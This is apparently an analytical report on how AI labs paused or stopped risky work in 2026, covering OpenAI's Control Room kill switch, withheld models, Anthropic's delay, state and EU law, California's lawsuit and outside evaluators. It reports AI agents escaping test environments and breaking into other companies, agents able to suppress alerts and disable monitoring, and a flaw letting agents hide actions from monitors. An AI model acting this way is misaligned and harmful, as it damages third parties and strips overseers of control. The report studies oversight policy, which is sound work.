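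The run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allowed. The alert and the reviewer were both prompt, and the delay came in deciding whether to stop the run. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had failed to stop automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". People apparently took the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that the run might not need to be stopped.

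The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and a simple calculation shows why it should. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and letting a real breach continue does 100. If the chance that an alert is real is p, pausing is better whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above about 1%. With these invented numbers, staff should stop a run even if they are 95% sure that the alert is false.

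On 28 September, OpenAI proposed automatically pausing a run when nobody acknowledges an alert. That would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody had acknowledged the alert. A safer version would halt the run unless a reviewer records a reason for calling the alert false within the time limit.

The last step is now much faster. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes as a system of permissions. Every research job gets an identifier, and the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission before they produce more output. An order to stop withdraws that permission. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35-second delay in stopping a job to zero. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case.

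If Control Room fails, every request for output is refused by default. The Insider reported in November that this default already covered research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, by contrast, the models kept answering while their filters were off.

The same permissions could enforce a review date. If a job's permission expired when its safety case did, nobody would have to notice that a review was overdue, and the team running the job would have a strong reason to finish the review on time.

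Almost all of the time OpenAI's limits allow comes before anyone gives the order. If Control Room had existed in September and staff had hesitated just as long, it would have saved very little of the two and a half hours.

The improvement will be larger if the order to stop can be automatic. The Insider reports that the monitor watching each frontier training run can trigger a stop through Control Room. If an alert had done this after 15 minutes on 20 September, the run could have ended within the next minute. But automatic stops will also interrupt harmless work, and researchers who lose enough of it will press for a less sensitive monitor. In early December, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that OpenAI had published no figures on how often it had used Control Room to end a job or how many of the alerts behind those stops were false. Those figures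 would be better evidence than the 35-second limit of whether the rule is working.

### The model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, in a list of the year's incidents, dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. OpenAI said it had to balance the new model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

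The framework doesn't clearly cover such a model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its High and Critical levels to three "tracked" areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Undermining safeguards and acting autonomously over long periods were only research categories, for which OpenAI had not yet developed proper tests. A model therefore doesn't cross a threshold by overstepping its authority. The behaviour could still matter indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, which seems likely, OpenAI needed safeguards adequate for a Critical model, and a tendency to ignore limits would make it harder to show that it had them.

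This case is the best evidence that OpenAI can act on an unwelcome finding before releasing a model. In April 2025 it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Seventeen months later, researchers' concerns contributed to the cancellation of a planned release. The earlier failure may have helped, since OpenAI promised afterwards to let behaviour problems block a launch. The agent's escape eight days before the announcement must also have made the researchers' concerns more believable.

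The hold applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and by November its website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest advances. Releasing some models in a series and holding back another is reasonable if they differ in ability or behaviour, and it also means the company gives up much less. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had withheld.

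### How the stops spread to Anthropic and Meta

The Hugging Face incident influenced decisions outside OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins it had found while reviewing old evaluation records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

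Stopping the evaluations also had a downside for safety, because a company that doesn't test a model's hacking ability learns less about it and may have to base its next release decision on older evidence. But these tests were themselves putting outsiders at risk, so a temporary halt was easy to justify.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar incident in which its Muse model broke into another company after a mistake in the setup of a cyber test gave the model internet access. In September, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company delayed a Muse model for safety and security reasons. He didn't tie the delay to a written rule. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and used Meta's delay as an example of a company handling the problem itself.

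An incident doesn't always lead to a known stop. KTVU's list includes Google's disclosure on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, and the list mentions no pause. Two companies with similar findings will look very different in a table of stops if one reacts within days of the incident and the other reacts to a journalist's question.

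### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

Anthropic's announcement in November was the broadest of the year, and the company insists that no incident prompted it. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described what the company was doing about it.

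Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next generation of models. It will use the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, beyond the dozens it had already moved, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The delay applies to one large training run, and smaller experiments continue.

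Anthropic is also holding back models it has already trained. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* refers to only some frontier models, and says Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse must reach a higher standard before it releases them. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

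Amodei denied that the training delay resulted from a safety or security incident, or from a credible concern that one had occurred. His denial does not cover test results, so a finding about what a model could do might still have contributed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts think they are overblown or mistaken.

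A finding from METR probably did matter in Anthropic's decision to wait. According to UNN, METR's November study found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition of a "highly capable" model. Even a clear doubling would not have obliged the company to wait, because its promises to delay also depend on its competitors.

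The three measures end in different ways. Anthropic can start pre-training in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and may extend the delay if it isn't. It will release the withheld models when its misuse safeguards are good enough. The 14-day wait before a new model can help with capabilities research ends automatically, even if nobody has looked for problems, although Anthropic will presumably use the time for tests. If a named person had to review the test results before the wait could end, ending it would require a decision.

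Critics thought the measures were too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development and an international agreement. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate that agreement. If he is right, six weeks makes almost no difference to the final risk, though it could still be enough time to close some security holes before there are more valuable weights to steal.

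Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". The promise is about as broad as a stop rule can be, but it has no trigger, no standard of evidence and no one responsible for checking. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong and act on it. A company whose business depends on AI being safe to build needs to decide in advance what would count as evidence that it isn't.

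### Willing or required?

Amodei wrote in his essay that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". In the twelve cases, companies were often willing to hold back, but little required them to.

Defenders of the frameworks can point to successes. Anthropic's policy made it protect Opus 4 before anyone had been harmed. OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capabilities gave staff a reason to tighten security around Astra while the evidence was still uncertain. Frameworks also help indirectly, because a company that has promised to test its models employs people who know how to test them, and those people can help when an unexpected problem appears. Without such people, OpenAI might not have recognised what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

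A written rule clearly or probably required action in only three of the twelve cases, and in those three it never produced a full stop on time. Anthropic released Opus 4 as planned. OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra, although its framework refers to halting further development. Under the 30-minute rule, the September run should have ended about two hours before staff stopped it. The broadest stops, including the August and September pauses and Anthropic's November delay, went beyond anything the companies had promised.

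Not every stop followed an incident. Six did: the GPT-4o update, the long-horizon model, OpenAI's pauses in July, August and September, and Anthropic's halted evaluations. Five others followed tests or were precautionary, and the reason for Meta's delay is unclear. Still, the year's incidents probably made the later precautions easier to take. OpenAI seems unlikely to have cancelled a flagship release over unauthorised behaviour if it had not already seen what such behaviour by its agents could lead to.

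The record is also biased, because a stop usually becomes public, while a decision to carry on despite a worrying finding may leave no trace outside the company. The twelve cases of restraint therefore can't show how often companies failed to hold back. In other cases, the company doesn't learn of a problem until weeks later. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered only on 11 August that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health portal on 18 June, so it could not respond for almost eight weeks.

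A voluntary stop protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts, but nobody can count on the next one. These pauses were fairly short, and the companies could afford them. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after its announcement, which counts slightly against Holden Karnofsky's fear that a company stopping alone would look deluded to investors. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would treat a year-long pause, and neither company has yet had to choose between a rule and its commercial survival.

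The next restart decision is due in January, when Anthropic must judge whether it has made enough progress to begin pre-training, but it has not published what would count as enough. If it had named a few conditions in November, such as a security test that outside attackers must fail or a review that a named person must sign, others could have checked whether the delay ended because of the safety work or because the planned date had arrived.

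## Who outside the company can check or enforce these rules?

Anthropic can begin its delayed training run in January without asking anyone outside the company. It announced the delay voluntarily, and no regulator has to agree that the safety work is finished.

A company's rule becomes an obligation when somebody outside can penalise the company for breaking it or order it to comply. Legislators can require companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and courts can treat a false promise about safety as a misleading business practice. A company can also sign a binding agreement with a public authority, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it needed California's attorney general to clear its restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of a Politico report, describes the agreement as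 requiring an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general, who also had to clear the restructuring, described OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as able to halt a release. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to weaken that committee than to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, as the law is formally called, a large developer must write, publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risks. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and the law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The developer must also:

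- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury

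The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about an important release. Publicity and a state investigation may worry the company more.

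The reporting duty is narrow. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector* lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if it met this fourth definition. A later discovery at OpenAI fits that definition better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's lawyers noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

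A more basic weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes the rules it must obey. Suppose one company promises to withdraw a model if its filter stops fewer than 95% of test attacks, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both filters fall to 91% and both companies keep their models deployed, only the first has clearly broken the law. This gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. The law requires each framework to describe the company's thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but it sets no minimum for how precise or strict they must be. A company may also relax its framework before a release, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

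New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state's financial regulator will house an office to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have given the state a standard of its own to enforce, but lawmakers dropped the ban when they brought the act closer to California's.

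Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Under SB 53, the attorney general mostly has to learn of a breach from company documents, a leak or an incident, while an auditor can look for one before anything goes wrong. An audit doesn't by itself stop a release, and a yearly one may come months after the decision it examines.

### How European law differs

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements that don't depend on a company's own promises. A developer whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a severe risk on a large scale, must evaluate the model, reduce the risk, protect the model and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still obey the law.

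The code comes closer than the American laws to requiring owners and review dates. Signatories make members of senior management responsible for managing systemic risks, and assign other people to support them, oversee them and check their work. This gives each risk an owner, but not each safety claim the company relies on. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if that explanation no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also update it every six months unless one of the code's exceptions applies, such as when the company is about to release a more capable model.

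If a signatory concludes that the risk isn't acceptable, the code requires it to act before going ahead, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it from sale. The company makes this judgement first, but the European Commission can challenge it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

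| Source of the obligation | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Not directly |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not directly |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes, within the EU |
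| California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | A court, usually at the attorney general's request | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment of money and profits | Yes, by court order |
| White House Accord | Nobody | None | No |

The Commission's powers are the strongest in the table, but they are only four months old and apply to models on the European market. Its authority over a model that a company trains in California and uses only on its own computers is much less certain. This gap is serious because internal use can affect other companies, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

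### Two complaints under California's new law

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework appeared to require protections against misalignment at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the violation, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods.

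OpenAI's reading may have been what its staff intended. But the company both wrote the sentence and decided what it meant after the release. A regulator that wanted to enforce the framework would first have to show that the sentence's grammar supports a different reading.

The second complaint followed the release of Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This claim is easier to test, because anyone can check whether the assessments are public. Neither complaint has led to a publicly known penalty or ruling. This doesn't show that OpenAI complied, since attorneys general often investigate quietly and may decline to pursue a real breach.

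### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Bonta's office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but does not mention SB 53. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls.

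The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under close monitoring. According to the state, OpenAI instead removed safeguards from its experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

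In its nuisance claim, California argues that unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state doesn't need to show that OpenAI promised anything, so a nuisance claim could also apply to a company with a vague framework or none.

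A victory on the first claim would make it risky for a company to overstate its safeguards, even in a blog post. Companies might respond by saying less, but SB 53 limits how far they can do so because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report on new models.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger figure is OpenAI's own count. The incidents aren't all confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. Still, a state investigation revealed a total that OpenAI hadn't given in months of voluntary disclosures.

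California says it needs much more information from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) adds that the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

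OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said the company had worked openly to understand the problem and would keep cooperating with the attorney general. OpenAI also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards in a statement to the Associated Press. The point about other labs helps somewhat against the nuisance claim, since it suggests that the problem is hard to avoid, but it is a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public.

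The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties are hard to predict because the law leaves room to argue about what counts as one violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer OpenAI had misled, the total could be far higher.

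The orders probably matter more. A judge could require OpenAI to halt any future run whose monitoring fails. OpenAI's leadership could no longer waive that rule on its own, because breaking it would put the company in contempt of court. But a court is too slow to stop a training run that has already gone wrong. California sued four months after the attack, while the September run lasted less than three hours.

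The case has barely begun, and no court had ruled on the allegations by late November. A week after the filing, Reuters' report *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covered only Bonta's account of the suit.

Four non-profits want a similar order against more companies. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SB 53 doesn't let private groups seek its penalties, so they too rely on the older Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe.

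### Protection for employees who speak up

Outsiders often need an employee to tell them where to look. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate.

The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose jobs don't directly involve those risks. She also criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Her objection to the exclusions is reasonable. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons failed on a platform for contractors, and a contractor could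 easily be the first person to notice such a fault.

An older California law fills part of the gap by protecting employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. Since SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework, an engineer with no safety duties could report a breach under the older law. Contractors may still lack protection. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act breaches.

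None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether OpenAI was right depends on what they shared, which isn't public. But SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected them, because METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI's management. Employees who saw what happened may tell future evaluators less.

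### Reviews that companies invite

Companies can also allow outside review without a law requiring it. Anthropic invites outside reviews of its Risk Reports as well as the roughly annual check of its procedures. Reviews of the evidence can reveal more than checks of procedure. Checking only signatures and deadlines would not have revealed METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold for automated research.

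METR can publish its criticism of a Risk Report, but it can't delay a model. If METR persuaded the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though, the trustees could put real pressure on Anthropic through their say over its directors. So far, the published reviews have mostly shown outsiders where experts disagree with the company.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for breaking it. However, a company that publicly said it followed the accord while ignoring it could still face a claim for misleading the public, as OpenAI now does over its own assurances.

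The accord has already had some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its new outside assessments "support our commitments" under the accord.

### What the evaluators at OpenAI may see

On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman had said OpenAI would do the same, which is a more specific promise than the accord requires. OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says the researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents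 hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently reveal what it had removed. The company said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November involve four organisations and cover more ground:

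| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a narrower study than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, still awaits agreement |
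| Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; selected models and staff; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Training runs, unwanted behaviour and ways to improve alignment | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

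All four have relevant expertise and will see material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models and records of training. METR can decide what to investigate within its chosen run. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

This is still well short of an employee's access. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack channels and that their projects are short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and in many cases approves each team member. The article contrasts this with METR's October proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

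The three dismissed researchers think the agreements retreat from Altman's promise and would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. "Nobody had a good answer", he wrote. The researchers have reason to resent OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

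OpenAI's announcement says the company developed the terms with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and describes the agreements as a first phase. Reuters reports that companies also worry evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. That concern is fair when an evaluator may later work for or advise a competitor. It could justify secure computers, confidentiality agreements and a temporary ban on such work, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose which of its staff an evaluator may interview.

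Open-ended access matters most for problems that nobody expected. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters stayed off on the contractor platforms for eleven months. An assessor with an agreed list of questions about the public product's filters could have done excellent work without discovering this. Someone who could freely read engineers' messages or examine the company's systems would have had a better chance. But more access creates more work. METR and Redwood's researchers had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people.

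Apollo's publication terms are better than the summer pilot's. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will at least know which parts of the argument to trust less.

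Another term could cause more trouble because it bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless Apollo can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If a scientist told Apollo that managers had heard and ignored a serious warning before a release, training data and test scores would not show whether that happened. If OpenAI then refused to confirm the account, Apollo could disclose the refusal but might have to leave out the warning.

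### Does anyone check whether findings changed decisions?

No outside party currently checks or enforces these rules routinely. Anthropic's compliance reviewers check procedures, and METR examines the evidence behind a risk rating. California is reviewing decisions made before an attack. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

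Transluce may come closest to tracing individual safety findings through a company from the outside. It and OpenAI have said they intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they have not announced a firm agreement. The assessment would include information on how test results inform release decisions, which falls short of tracing individual findings.

A proper check could be fairly simple. A reviewer would pick perhaps twenty serious findings at random from the past six months and ask, for each one, who received it, which safety claim it affected, what the company decided and why. Not every finding needs to have changed a decision. In the invented company, managers might have had good reasons to release the model despite the forty-volunteer study, such as a filter that testers couldn't defeat. But they should have written those reasons down before the release,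 and the owner of the safety claim should recognise them.

Checking twenty cases would probably reveal a common failure but could easily miss a rare one. If one finding in five had never reached a decision-maker, the reviewer would have about a 99% chance of discovering at least one such case. If the rate were one in fifty, the chance would be about 33%.

The reviewer would also have to draw the sample from a complete list. If OpenAI's assessors had relied on the incidents the company made public, they would have chosen from 27 cases instead of more than 80. California obtained the larger number through an official investigation, and the European Commission could demand similar records for models on the EU market. OpenAI's assessors have no comparable power and must rely on what the company agrees to show them.
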